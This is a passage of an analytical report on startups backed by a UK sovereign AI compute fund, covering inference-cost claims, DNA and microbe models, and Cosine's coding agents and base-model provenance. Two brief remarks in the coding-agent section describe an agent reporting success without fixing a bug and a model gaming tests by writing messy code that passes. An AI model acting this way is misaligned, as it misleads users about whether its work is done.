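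A bigger problem is that the tests seem to change the model and the chip at the same time, most clearly in DCVC's comparison of Llama 70B with ChatGPT 5. Llama 70B is much smaller and older, and would be cheaper to run on any chip, including Nvidia's. OpenAI does not release ChatGPT 5 for others to run, so the cost used for it was presumably a price that included OpenAI's profit. A fair test of mixed hardware would run the same models on a uniform cluster and a mixed one, and compare the costs.

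Academic researchers have come closer to that test. In *HexGen-2*, Jiang, Yan and Yuan (2025) kept the model fixed and split prefill and decode across a mixture of GPUs. On the same budget, their system produced an average of 1.3 times, and up to twice, the output of the best existing systems. It also matched their performance on a 30% smaller budget. In *RouteLLM*, Ong and colleagues (2025) studied the other half of Callosum's method. They trained a program to send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, which in some cases more than halved the cost without lowering the quality of the answers.

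The two studies suggest that a 70% saving is plausible, and that much of it may come from choosing cheaper models. As a rough comparison, if the chips saved 30% and the models saved 50% of what remained, the total saving would be 65%. The GPUs in *HexGen-2* all came from Nvidia and resembled each other far more than they resemble a Cerebras wafer, so a more varied mixture of chips could save more, though it would also be harder to manage.

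The speed figures depend more on the hardware. Futurum Group's *AWS Rises to the Agentic AI Moment With Cerebras Integration* reports Cerebras's claim that its chips write answers up to 15 times as fast as conventional ones, and adds that this would matter "if validated at scale". If writing takes up 80% of a task's time and becomes 15 times as fast, the whole task becomes about four times as fast, close to Callosum's result in financial services. If writing takes up only half the time, the task becomes a little under twice as fast. Callosum's advantage should therefore shrink on jobs with long prompts and short answers.

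Even if mixing chips works well, competitors may profit from it instead of Callosum. DCVC argues that there is room for a neutral supplier because the large cloud companies have a vested interest in their own chips and models. The argument has some merit, but AWS already sells a service that pairs its chips with another company's, and Nvidia sells its own mixed system. Startups are competing too. *Marlowe raises a $277M seed* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an American company founded in May that plans data centres around chips from AMD and Etched. Callosum's best customers may be those who already own several kinds of chip and don't want any one supplier to decide how to use them.

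### Doubleword: batching and compression

Doubleword, a London company, focuses on AI work that doesn't need immediate results. In March 2026 it described its core product as a hosted service for large jobs such as processing documents or testing models, and advised against using the service for chat. Customers could pay full price for an immediate answer, wait about an hour for up to 50% off, or wait up to 24 hours for up to 75% off.

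Waiting saves money because it makes batching easier. A chat service must answer within a second or so, even at four in the morning, when few people are using it and much of its chips' capacity goes unused. Doubleword can hold back a request until it has many similar ones, or until a chip is free. Because an interrupted overnight job can resume later, Doubleword can also rent "spot" capacity, which cloud companies sell cheaply on condition that they can take it back at short notice.

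Compression makes the model smaller, usually by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. At half a byte per weight, the 70 GB model shrinks to 35 GB and a single user's maximum speed doubles to about 96 tokens a second. The freed memory brings a larger gain, because an H100 would then have room for about 136 conversations of 2,000 tokens and could write about 5,700 tokens a second in total, four and a half times as many as before. But rounding introduces errors. A model may lose little accuracy on simple questions and noticeably more on long calculations, so a careful supplier tests each compressed model before selling it.

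Doubleword also uses speculative decoding, which takes advantage of idle arithmetic units. A small model quickly drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it processes a prompt. If four drafted tokens pass the check, the chip has read the large model's weights once instead of four times. If the first token fails, the whole draft is wasted. The method helps most when a chip is serving few users, because a full batch already keeps the arithmetic units busy.

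### Running models on the customer's own systems

In its launch announcement, the government put more weight on another part of Doubleword's business. It said regulated companies and public bodies can use Doubleword's software to run and audit models inside their own secure environments, without depending on foreign cloud platforms. A hospital, for example, could have a model summarise patient records without sending them to another company.

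This requires open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, because a customer cannot install a model that its developer keeps private. It also requires a gateway, the program that receives each request, checks who sent it, passes it to the right model and keeps a log. Doubleword has published the code of its own gateway, Control Layer, and claims that it adds 450 times less overhead than LiteLLM, a popular alternative. That probably saves customers little money, because a gateway's delay is normally small compared with the several seconds a model takes to write an answer.

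Doubleword's hosted service can fill its chips by batching requests from many customers, but a chip installed privately at a hospital serves only that hospital. The savings Doubleword advertises for its hosted service therefore do not carry over to a private installation. Compression and speculative decoding still help there, and the hospital may reasonably decide that confidentiality is worth the higher cost per token.

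### Doubleword's savings

Doubleword advertises savings of up to 97% against real-time services, but its largest figures come from comparing different models. In March it compared the price of Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight Chinese model, with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A million output tokens from Qwen cost $1.20 overnight, against $12.50 for Anthropic's delayed service, a saving of 90%. Much of the difference comes from the models themselves. Qwen3.5-397B uses only about 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, which makes it fairly cheap for anyone to run, and Anthropic's price also has to help pay for developing Claude.

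A later comparison on Doubleword's website has the same weakness. The company offers GLM-5.3 for about a quarter of the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it calls the closed-source equivalent. GLM scores 44.8 on the intelligence index the company uses, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 47. A customer who doesn't need the extra points can save money by switching to GLM, but could also buy it from another supplier. Comparing Doubleword's price for GLM with other suppliers' prices would be more useful.

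Doubleword's *Models & Pricing* lists a million tokens of output from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at $0.60 in real time, $0.48 in the middle tier and $0.30 for delivery within 24 hours, so a customer who can wait up to a day pays half. For another model, Muse Spark Open, the price is $4.25 at all three speeds. These prices don't measure how efficient Doubleword's software is, because a young company may sell below cost to attract customers or keep part of a saving as profit.

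Doubleword has also published small trials on particular tasks. In one, a compact Qwen model extracted information from 626 scanned receipts for 12 cents. Doubleword reports that the model did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at a twelfth of the cost. The result is believable for a narrow job like reading receipts, but it is little evidence of how the model would do on harder work.

### The allocation and the December contract

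In its announcements, the fund did not say what Doubleword would use its supercomputer time for. Nor did Meryem Arik, the chief executive, when she praised the fund at the launch. Sovereign AI said it chose the company for its work on optimisation and compression, and because models need to be affordable to run as well as to train. The most likely use is therefore research, such as compressing many models in different ways and measuring what each loses, or training the small models used in speculative decoding.

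Such work uses a lot of computing, but usually much less than training a large model from scratch. One of the fund's tests was a material need for computing, and on the public evidence Doubleword's need is less clear than that of a company training a foundation model.

Doubleword next received public support on 2 December 2026, when Narayan named it as one of the first two winners of the government's AI procurement scheme in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). The contract is worth £2 million over 18 months, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026). Doubleword will give the government access to open-weight models on computers in the UK, with the aim of halving the cost of each unit of AI output, according to Military Technologies' *First Sovereign AI procurement contracts go to Arondite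 and Doubleword* (2026).

This could become the best evidence on either company, because a customer will be able to compare the bills, but that depends on the baseline. The price of running a model of a given quality tends to fall anyway, so if the cost halves between December 2026 and the middle of 2028, Doubleword may have caused little of the fall. The government would learn more by comparing Doubleword's cost with what other suppliers charge for the same models at the same time.

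### "Cheaper supercomputing"

The government titled its launch announcement *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. "Cheaper supercomputing" probably refers to Callosum, whose software the government credits in the announcement with "orders-of-magnitude improvements in performance and cost". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, but Callosum's published results show tasks running at three to five times lower cost and up to seven times faster, and the company chose those tasks itself.

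"Supercomputing" is also misleading. A supercomputer is a very large machine whose processors work together on problems such as forecasting the weather or training a model. Callosum and Doubleword have published savings on inference, much of which runs in ordinary commercial data centres. Neither company builds supercomputers or has shown that it can make training cheaper. None of the first seven companies to receive support builds chips, although the same announcement said they were building "computer chips". Callosum sells "orchestration rather than silicon", in the words of Dina, but it told Kahn in February that it also planned to start building some hardware infrastructure. The fund later backed chip makers, including OLIX in August, as the Cabinet Office announced, and Fractile in November, according to *Fractile's $720M Series C Funds UK AI Chip for 2027 Launch* (Hart, 2026).

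"Cheaper AI inference" would have been more accurate than the official phrase, though the official phrase could still come true in one respect. Among the UK's public AI supercomputers, Isambard-AI uses Nvidia chips and Dawn uses Intel chips. Researchers who move a program from one machine to the other may have to rewrite parts of it, and software like Callosum's could in principle spare them that work. DCVC reports that the government's AI hardware plan names Callosum, but that doesn't mean the machines will run its software.

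## Prima Mente and Twig Bio: models trained on biological data

Prima Mente and Twig Bio build new models from biological data, whereas Callosum and Doubleword try to make existing models cheaper to run. Prima Mente, which has offices in London and San Francisco, trains its Pleiades models on human DNA and wants to use them to detect and understand brain diseases. Twig, a London company, is developing CANOPY, a model that predicts how much of a chemical an engineered microbe will make. Both have published early results, and both seem to be limited at least as much by a lack of experimental data as by a lack of computing power.

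### How a model learns from DNA

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. If each letter is a token, a model can train on DNA much as a language model trains on text, by predicting the next letter. Nobody has to label the data, because the next letter in the DNA is the right answer.

A model that predicts well has learned patterns, such as those that tend to appear where a gene begins. It represents each stretch of DNA as a list of numbers called an embedding, and stretches with similar properties tend to get similar numbers. Researchers can then train a much smaller program on the embeddings to answer a question, such as which type of cell the DNA came from. The small program usually needs far fewer labelled examples than a model trained from scratch. The large model can also generate new DNA by predicting one letter after another.

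Developers choose different data for different purposes. The training data for Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, covers species across the tree of life and includes labels for them. AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, learns only from human and mouse DNA, according to *What Can Epigenomic Foundation Models Reveal About Biology?* Prima Mente uses human DNA and adds information about the chemical marks attached to it.

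### Why blood might reveal brain disease

Almost every cell in the body has the same DNA, but a neuron and a liver cell use different genes. Epigenetic marks help control which genes a cell uses without changing the sequence of DNA letters. In DNA methylation, one of the best-studied marks, a small chemical group attaches to a C. Methylation patterns differ between cell types and can change with age and disease.

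Dying cells release short pieces of DNA, known as cell-free DNA, into the blood. Most of it comes from blood cells, but some may come from the brain, and its methylation helps indicate its source. A blood sample might therefore show signs of brain damage. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* applied this idea by comparing blood from 35 patients and 35 healthy people. *Epigenetic profiles of tissue informative CpGs inform ALS disease status and progression* applied it to motor neurone disease and found it promising for diagnosis and monitoring, so the evidence for it does not come from Prima Mente alone.

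The length of the fragments may also carry information. DNA in a cell winds around clusters of proteins, and when the cell dies, enzymes tend to cut it between the clusters. Many fragments are therefore about 167 letters long, with 147 around one cluster plus a short link to the next. Disease could change how cells die and so change the mix of lengths.

These signals are hard to measure reliably. *MethConvTransformer* (2026), which describes another AI model for detecting Alzheimer's, notes that methylation signatures vary substantially between tissues and between studies. A pattern that separates patients from healthy people in one hospital's samples may not work in another's.

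### What Prima Mente has published

*Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis, Ganbat and colleagues, 2025) introduced models with 90 million, 600 million and 7 billion parameters. The models were trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, most of it from a dataset that Prima Mente has not made public. Each token represents either a DNA letter or a methyl group. Other developers handle methylation differently. *Methylation-Aware Embedding Geometry Emerges from Bisulfite Pretraining in DNA Language Models* (Xiao, Butrus and Hunkapiller, 2026) relied on a laboratory treatment that turns an unmethylated C into a T, so methylation appears in the training data as a difference in letters.

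The largest Pleiades model came first in 15 of 18 standard genome-reading tasks, such as finding the switches that turn genes on. Decoding Bio's *BioByte 127* reports that Prima Mente's researchers corrected a bias in the tests before comparing the model with two older DNA models, Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2. Pleiades also beat a version of Evo 2 at generating cell-free DNA with realistic methylation, but that comparison favours Pleiades because Evo 2 was not trained on methylation data.

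The medical results matter more for Prima Mente's plans. GEN, a biotechnology news publication, reported that Pleiades had an 89% success rate in detecting early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. The rate rose to 97% when researchers combined Pleiades with protein markers such as p-tau217, a form of the protein tau that increases in the blood in Alzheimer's. GEN did not say what counted as a success or give a figure for the protein markers alone. Studies of p-tau217 alone often report accuracy above 90%, so Pleiades may have contributed only a small part of the 97%.

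The number of patients was also small. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the Alzheimer's data as more than 30 billion DNA fragments from 81 people, or roughly 370 million per person. About half of the people had a diagnosis. Prima Mente's program kept the fragments from relevant parts of the genome, combined their embeddings into a summary of each part, and combined the summaries into a prediction for each person.

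Billions of fragments help the model learn what human DNA looks like, but they do not make up for learning the signs of Alzheimer's from only 81 people. If 89% means that the program classified 72 of 81 people correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 94%. It could be lower for patients elsewhere if they differ from these 81 people.

A later paper on the same models, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, gives no detection rate for either disease in its abstract. It focuses on reading the genome and reports that larger versions did better on every task. That focus may only reflect what suits a machine learning conference, but the evidence for the diagnostic claim still comes mainly from the 2025 work.

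### What the model seems to have noticed

Goodfire, an American company that studies how AI models reach their answers, examined Pleiades to find out which signals it used. Nine internal features accounted for most of its Alzheimer's predictions, and all nine tracked fragment length. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's to methylation.

Goodfire then built simpler classifiers from measurements that a person can understand and tested them on 25 people from a separate Oxford group. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The scores do not measure the performance of Pleiades itself.

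| Information used | AUROC on 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated mix of cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All of these together | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The result is encouraging for blood testing but raises doubts about Pleiades, whose main novelty is methylation. Pleiades may use finer patterns than Goodfire's averages capture, and methylation did seem to help in combination. But with only 25 people, the intervals overlap so much that even the ranking is uncertain.

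Fragment length could also reflect how staff handled the blood. If a sample waits too long before processing, white blood cells burst and add longer pieces of DNA. If patients' samples were handled differently from healthy people's, the difference could look like a sign of disease. Goodfire warned that fragment length might track such a confounder. The separate Oxford group partly checks for this, and a much larger group would show whether handling explains the result.

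### What a clinical test still needs

Other blood tests give an idea of the evidence required. *Blood test powered by AI could transform diagnosis of dementia*, from Washington University in St Louis, describes a classifier that researchers trained on 15 blood proteins from more than 3,200 people, then tested on 225 others whose brains pathologists had examined after death. Examining the brain is more reliable than a doctor's diagnosis.

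Researchers on READ-OUT, a British study led from Oxford, plan to test several blood markers in 3,165 people. The study's registry entry, reproduced in Syfrah (2025), lists comparisons with brain scans and spinal fluid. The researchers will also check whether a second sample from the same person gives the same result and whether processing delays change it. Oxford Health's *Trial for blood tests to diagnose dementia accepts first participants* adds that they will study whether results should be interpreted differently for people from different ethnic backgrounds or with conditions such as kidney disease.

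The chance that a positive result is correct also depends on how many of the people tested have the disease. Suppose a test correctly identifies 89% of people with Alzheimer's and 89% of people without it. In a clinic where half of 1,000 patients have the disease, it gives 445 correct positives and 55 false ones, so 89% of positive results are right. If only 100 of the 1,000 have the disease, it gives 89 correct positives and 99 false ones, so more than half of positive results are wrong. A success rate from a study with roughly equal numbers of patients and healthy people is therefore a poor guide to how the test would work as a general screen.

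An accurate test also has to change what doctors do. According to EMJ's *NHS Clinics Launch Alzheimer's Blood Test Trial*, the ADAPT trial of the p-tau217 blood test will give half of its 1,100 participants their results within three months and the rest after 12 months. The trial will examine whether earlier results speed up diagnosis and improve care. Prima Mente will have to show that Pleiades adds enough to this simpler protein test to justify the cost of sequencing DNA.

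Prima Mente has started a larger study, SANDBOX, which opened in Wales in October 2025 and aims to enrol 1,000 patients across Britain. According to MediWales' *Groundbreaking research study into earlier diagnosis of dementia opens in Wales* (2025), patients take blood, genetic and online memory tests after a GP refers them to a memory clinic, and software helps doctors decide whom to see first. During the study, the tests supplement the usual NHS process. NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX* lists a start date of September 2026 for its Edinburgh site, almost a year after the Welsh launch.

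SANDBOX could supply the numbers that the 2025 work lacked, but its design makes Pleiades hard to judge. The pathway includes p-tau217 and memory tests, which might produce a good result without the DNA analysis. The researchers would need to report accuracy with and without Pleiades. Ideally, someone outside the company would do the analysis, because the chief investigator, Ivan Koychev of Imperial College London, is also Prima Mente's head of clinical translation.

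### How Twig designs microbes

Companies can engineer yeast or bacteria to turn sugar into chemicals, including fuels, medicines and ingredients for consumer products. A strain is a genetic variety of a microbe, and strain design means choosing genetic changes that make it produce more of the desired chemical. The usual measure is titer, the concentration of the chemical in the fermentation tank. If the titer is too low, the product costs more to make and purify than customers will pay.

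Engineers work in a cycle. Suppose they want yeast to make a fragrance ingredient. They design a strain by choosing genes to add, remove or make more active, then build it by editing the yeast's DNA. They test it by growing the yeast and measuring the titer, then use what they learn to design the next strain. One round can take weeks or months. There are about 75 million ways to choose five changes from a list of 100, so nobody can test them all.

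A model can help at the design stage by ranking combinations before anyone builds them. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes how automated laboratories speed up building and testing by using robots to make and grow many strains at once. The laboratory's measurements then become training data for the model. Russ Tucker, Twig's chief executive, said at the launch that the company's automated platform had built the datasets used to train CANOPY. Public laboratories in the United States are also trying this approach. Berkeley Lab's *Foundational AI Models to Accelerate Biological Discovery* (2026) describes a project to link models for microbial engineering with automated tools.

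### What CANOPY does

CANOPY works differently from a language model. *Canopy* (Bowden, Legon and Surae, 2026) describes a network of 6.9 million items, including genes, proteins, chemicals, reactions and past experiments, joined by 11.2 million links. A link might record that a gene produces a certain protein, or that an experiment used a certain strain. Models from other developers first turn protein sequences, chemical structures and text into numbers, and CANOPY learns how the items relate.

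During training, the model learns to restore links that have been hidden from it, fill in missing properties, estimate how many links separate two items, and give similar embeddings to experiments that are close together in the network. Twig's researchers then train a small program on those embeddings to predict titer.

They tested CANOPY on 410 experiments whose results they had kept out of training, and scored it by R². A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means they are perfect. The largest version of CANOPY, with 3 billion parameters, scored 0.41. The best conventional method, which used only a list of experimental conditions, scored 0.24. CANOPY's typical error was about 23% smaller than the error from always guessing the average, and the conventional method's was about 13% smaller.

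Twig says it uses the model to decide which strains to build first. The model could be useful for that, but it is too inaccurate to replace fermentation. The comparison also does not show why CANOPY did better. The network may have helped, or the benefit may have come mostly from the borrowed protein and chemistry models, whose output the conventional method did not receive. Bowden and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a test without the network.

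The 0.41 may also somewhat overstate the model's performance. The researchers ran 1,200 trials to choose the model's settings and judged each by its predictions on held-out experiments. If those experiments included the 410 in the final test, the researchers partly fitted the model to the test data. They also divided the data by experiment, so the training and test sets may contain similar experiments from the same study. Predicting the titer of a new chemical in an unfamiliar microbe is probably harder.

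The network contains only 4,791 fermentation experiments. The paper lists unpublished company results as a source of titers but elsewhere describes all 4,791 experiments as taken from published literature, so it is unclear how many came from Twig's own laboratory. This makes Tucker's claim about the company's datasets hard to check. Twig plans to release the experiments from the literature, but it has not released its laboratory records or the trained model.

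The paper does not report a microbe that Twig designed using CANOPY, and the researchers write that they have not yet measured how much building and testing it saves. CANOPY won second place in the genomics category at the Nebius AI Discovery Awards in July 2026, according to LBIC's *twig bio takes 2nd place at the Nebius AI Discovery Awards* (2026). The prize included $50,000 of computing credits. The best evidence for CANOPY would be a trial in which engineers build one set of strains using CANOPY and another without it, then compare the titers.

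### How far a million GPU hours goes

Data from Nebius, Prima Mente's commercial computing supplier, give a rough idea of how much training the fund's maximum award allows. Nebius' *Scaling Pleiades* reports that a 10-billion-parameter test model processes about 9,000 tokens a second on each GPU. The estimates below assume that training time is proportional to the number of parameters and that the model is trained on all the data once. CANOPY's figure comes from Twig's paper.

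| Model | Parameters | Training data | GPU hours for one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANOPY, largest version | 3 billion | Network of 6.9 million items | 160 |
| Pleiades, largest version | 7 billion | 1.9 trillion tokens | About 40,000 |
| FINGERS-7B | 7 billion | 8 trillion tokens | About 170,000 |
| Evo 2, largest version | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion tokens | About 1.1 million |
| Possible new Pleiades | 10 billion | 60 trillion tokens | About 1.9 million |
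| Possible larger Pleiades | 100 billion | 60 trillion tokens | About 19 million |

*FINGERS-7B* describes a rival Alzheimer's model that learns mainly from gut microbe data and scored 0.92 at detecting the disease before symptoms. The model is the same size as the largest Pleiades model but was trained on about four times as many tokens. Evo 2 is a better indicator of the scale of leading models, and a maximum award would cover roughly one training run of Evo 2's size.

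A million GPU hours would make a real difference to Prima Mente, which is working through more than 60 trillion tokens of data and plans to build models with more than 100 billion parameters. Its published results improved with model size, which supports the case for larger models. But Prima Mente was already renting a large cluster from Nebius before the launch. The 16 machines in the reported test hold about 130 GPUs, which could supply more than a million GPU hours in a year. The free hours therefore add to a substantial commercial supply, and may partly save the company money it would otherwise have spent.

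Twig's need for computing time is less clear from its published work. Training the largest CANOPY model took 160 GPU hours, and the search for good settings took about 1,300 more. At the fund's valuation of about £4.67 an hour, together these would cost around £7,000. The average award to the six companies, half a million GPU hours, would be enough to train that model about 3,000 times, though Twig may have received much less.

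The published runs used Dawn in Cambridge, but the University of Bristol has said the startups' computing hours are on Isambard-AI, so the runs may have used an earlier or separate allocation. Twig plans to add far more protein sequences, predicted protein structures and a second model that proposes new designs, all of which could use much more computing power.

Even so, Bowden and colleagues found that a model six times as large raised R² only from 0.38 to 0.41, and they concluded that data was probably the limit. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the fund's requirement of a material need for computing. A few thousand more fermentation experiments might have helped Twig more than extra computing.

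### Was either company discovering drugs?

The government put "drug discovery" at the front of its launch headline, but the phrase does not appear in the announcement's descriptions of Prima Mente and Twig, the only two biology companies among the first seven startups.

Drug discovery usually begins with finding a target, a molecule in the body that a medicine could act on to change the course of a disease. Researchers then look for a compound that acts on it and test that compound in cells and animals before people. By April 2026, Prima Mente had started the first step, if that step is defined generously. It was building Parthenon, a system of simulated brain cells on which researchers can try out ideas for treatments. The AD Data Initiative's *Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative Doubles $1M Prize Competition for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) announced in March that Parthenon had won $1 million.

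But a promising simulation doesn't prove that a molecule is a good drug target. A molecule can change in Alzheimer's patients because of the disease without helping to cause it, and a drug that acts on it would then do nothing useful. *Deciphering the peripheral immune landscape of Alzheimer's disease* shows the kind of evidence researchers look for. It used genetic data from 894,710 people to argue that activity of a gene called PTK2B raises the risk of Alzheimer's, found the gene more active in people at later stages of the disease, and cited supporting experiments in animals. Fragment lengths in blood, the strongest signal in Pleiades, could be useful for diagnosis without identifying a drug target.

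Prima Mente wants to make medicines. Nebius describes Prima Mente's goal as making "a drug that saves lives", and GEN wrote that designing treatments in-house was "on Prima Mente's horizon", which suggests that the work had not begun. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* says that Prima Mente runs "clinical trials for new therapies", but this is probably a loose reference to SANDBOX. The Health Research Authority's *Project SANDBOX* describes a study of diagnosis and triage, with no experimental drug. None of these accounts names a drug that Prima Mente was developing.

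Twig's published work is less closely related to the headline. CANOPY could in principle help engineered microbes produce more of a medicine, but making a known drug more cheaply is manufacturing. The government itself described CANOPY as a tool for "sustainable manufacturing and bio-ingredients".

The state had supported drug discovery through OpenBind before the launch, and the fund later backed Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs. Neither was among the first seven. The trade publication pharmaphorum headlined its report on the launch more accurately, as *Neurology, biomanufacturing startups bag UK AI funding*.

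## Cosine and Odyssey: coding agents for closed networks, and world models

The government presented both Cosine and Odyssey as useful to defence. Cosine, a London company, sells AI agents that write and repair software, and customers can run them on networks with no outside connection. Odyssey, which has teams in Britain and California, builds world models that generate video in response to a user's actions and may also help robots learn to move. By early December 2026, Cosine had not released the model it was training with its supercomputer time. Odyssey had released several models and shown the latest controlling robots and a car, but its military uses were still only planned.

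### How a coding agent works

A language model can write code, but on its own it cannot look through the rest of a program or check that the code works. A coding agent gives the model tools to do both. *Genie 2.0* (Pullen, 2025), by Cosine's chief executive, describes an agent that finds the relevant code, plans a change, makes it, tests it and repeats the process until the work is ready for a person to see.

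Suppose a bank's program charges some customers interest twice. The program may be too long for the model to read at once, so the agent first searches for the parts that calculate interest. It edits them and runs the program's tests. If one fails, the agent adds the error message to the model's input and tries again. Cosine's first agent, Genie, had to send its code to an outside testing system and wait for the results. Genie 2 could run the code itself, which made each attempt quicker. But if the bank has no test for double charging, the agent may report success without fixing the error.

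Models are usually worse at old or rare programming languages because their training data contains fewer examples. Many bank systems still run on COBOL, for instance, but banks rarely publish their code. Cosine's *Introducing Lumen Outpost*, from May 2026, explains how the company trained its current coding model for COBOL, Fortran and other specialised languages. Cosine turned human-written material into many tasks whose solutions a computer can check, then used reinforcement learning to reward code that worked.

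A model rewarded only for passing tests may learn to write messy code that passes. Cosine therefore penalised duplicated code, dead code and needless complexity, and rewarded small changes that fit the existing program. Cognition, an American competitor that also trains coding models, sees the same problem. Its *Research* argues that tests have shown that models can write correct code, and should now measure whether the code is good.

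### Do Cosine's agents "top public benchmarks"?

In its April announcement, the government said Cosine's models and agents "top public benchmarks", but did not name the benchmarks. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026) used the same words two months later, so the wording probably came from Cosine.

| Date | Cosine's agent or model | Test | Score | Who made the test |
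|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Genie | SWE-bench | 30% | Academic researchers |
| May 2025 | Genie 2 | SWE-Lancer | 49% | OpenAI |
| May 2026 | Lumen Outpost | Niche-Bench (rare languages) | 53.9% | Cosine |
| May 2026 | Lumen Outpost | Slop-Bench (clean code) | 25.4% | Cosine |
| May 2026 | Lumen Outpost | Vibe-Bench (working with people) | 29.4% | Cosine |

SWE-bench asks an agent to fix real bugs in open-source programs. Cosine's *Introducing Genie, an AI software engineering model* reports the 30% score, and *Agentic Coding Strides Forward* confirms that it beat the previous record by more than 30 percent. According to Cosine, GPT-4 scored 1.31% without an agent's tools. By the end of 2025, however, leading general-purpose models were solving about 80% of a cleaned-up selection of the same tasks. That selection is somewhat easier, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

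SWE-Lancer uses programming jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do. Genie 2 passed 116 of 237 jobs (49%) and "earned" $88,250 of about $236,000 (37%), which suggests that it did better on the lower-paid and generally easier jobs. Pullen called this the best result at the time. *Cosine*, an entry in an online company directory, lists a score of 72% for Genie by April 2026, but this is weak evidence because the entry does not describe the test run and places the company in San Francisco.

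The government's statement was therefore reasonable for 2024 and May 2025, but probably out of date by the announcement in April 2026. The newer results don't show that it was still true, because Cosine designed those tests and trained Lumen Outpost for the qualities they measure. On Niche-Bench, the model led or tied in 9 of 13 languages and beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro overall, but both companies have since released stronger models. Without a recent score on a test that other developers also use, it is hard to say how far Cosine is behind the leaders of late 2026. It may still be ahead in a few rare languages that the large companies care less about.

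### Whose model is it?

Cosine has so far built on other companies' models. The first Genie was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with extra training. Lumen Outpost is a version of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cosine's training raised Kimi's score on Vibe-Bench from 22.7% to 29.4%, so most of the ability this test measures was already in Kimi. Cosine says Lumen Outpost is more than three times as cost-efficient as GPT-5.5, and some of that advantage probably comes from Kimi too.

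It is unclear whether Lumen Sovereign, the model Cosine is training with the fund's computing time, is a new model or an adaptation of an existing one. FinTech Global reported in *Cosine builds UK’s first sovereign frontier AI model* that Cosine would build it "from scratch", and Tech.eu reported that Cosine would not adapt it from an existing open-source checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model). But Cosine says in its technical summary, *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026), that it will "upcycle" a "known-good" design using "continual pre-training and expert expansion".

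The design is a mixture of experts, a model that contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In upcycling, a developer typically adds copies of a trained model's experts, then trains the enlarged model further so that the copies specialise in different things. The enlarged model starts with what the old one had learned instead of random numbers.

The computing budget also makes training from scratch unlikely. Cosine has 500,000 GPU hours for a model that uses 49.2 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million GPU hours to train V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the same efficiency, Cosine could train on about 2 trillion tokens, far too few for a model meant to compete with the best. Its 500,000 hours are a sensible budget for improving a model that someone else has trained.

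Cosine has not named the base model, but the published figures closely fit Mistral Large 3, an open-weight French model. Its language model has about 673 billion parameters and uses 39 billion per token. It has 128 experts of about 5.1 billion parameters each, and four of them process each token. The base model is probably not Kimi K2.6, which already has about a trillion parameters, the size Cosine plans to reach by enlarging a smaller model.

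Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* gives a likely design of 192 to 256 experts, with six handling each token. Adding 64 experts to Mistral Large 3 would give it 192 experts and about a trillion parameters. Using six experts per token instead of four would raise its active parameters from 39 billion to about 49.2 billion, the figure Cosine gives. Both models can also handle about 256,000 tokens at a time. This is strong circumstantial evidence that Cosine started from Mistral Large 3, though it could have used a related model with the same design.

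The reports of training "from scratch" may have come from a misunderstanding about data. Tech.eu says Cosine built all its training datasets in-house, but it could have used them to train someone else's model further.

### What an air-gapped system demands

An air-gapped system has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. According to Startups Magazine, organisations doing classified work are often not allowed to send code to foreign-managed servers, which rules out most commercial coding agents. Cosine installs its platform on the customer's own machines, so the code stays on site.

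The customer therefore needs a copy of the model's weights. OpenAI does not release GPT-4o's weights, so the first Genie could not have run this way. Yang Li, Cosine's co-founder, said in April 2026 that the company had been telling defence contractors for two years that it could work air-gapped. Cosine must have been using a different model or describing a plan.

An isolated agent also loses access to online manuals and software libraries. Staff have to check these for security and bring them in, along with every update to the model, so a customer with strict rules could easily end up using a model that is months out of date. If the agent keeps making the same mistake, Cosine can't see it and has to rely on the customer's description, which may leave out classified details.

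Chips are another large expense. Cosine's *Sovereign AI you control* lists two planned sizes of Lumen Sovereign, with 1 trillion and 200 billion parameters. A mixture-of-experts model needs less computation because it uses only some of its experts for each token, but all of them normally have to stay in memory because the next token may need any of them. The table assumes H100 chips with 80 GB of memory each, at the earlier rental price of $3 an hour, and rounds up the number of chips to leave room for the agent's working memory.

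| Version of Lumen Sovereign | Memory for the weights | Practical number of H100s | Cost for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, one byte each | 1,000 GB | 16 | $420,000 |
| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 500 GB | 8 | $210,000 |
| 200 billion parameters, one byte each | 200 GB | 4 | $105,000 |

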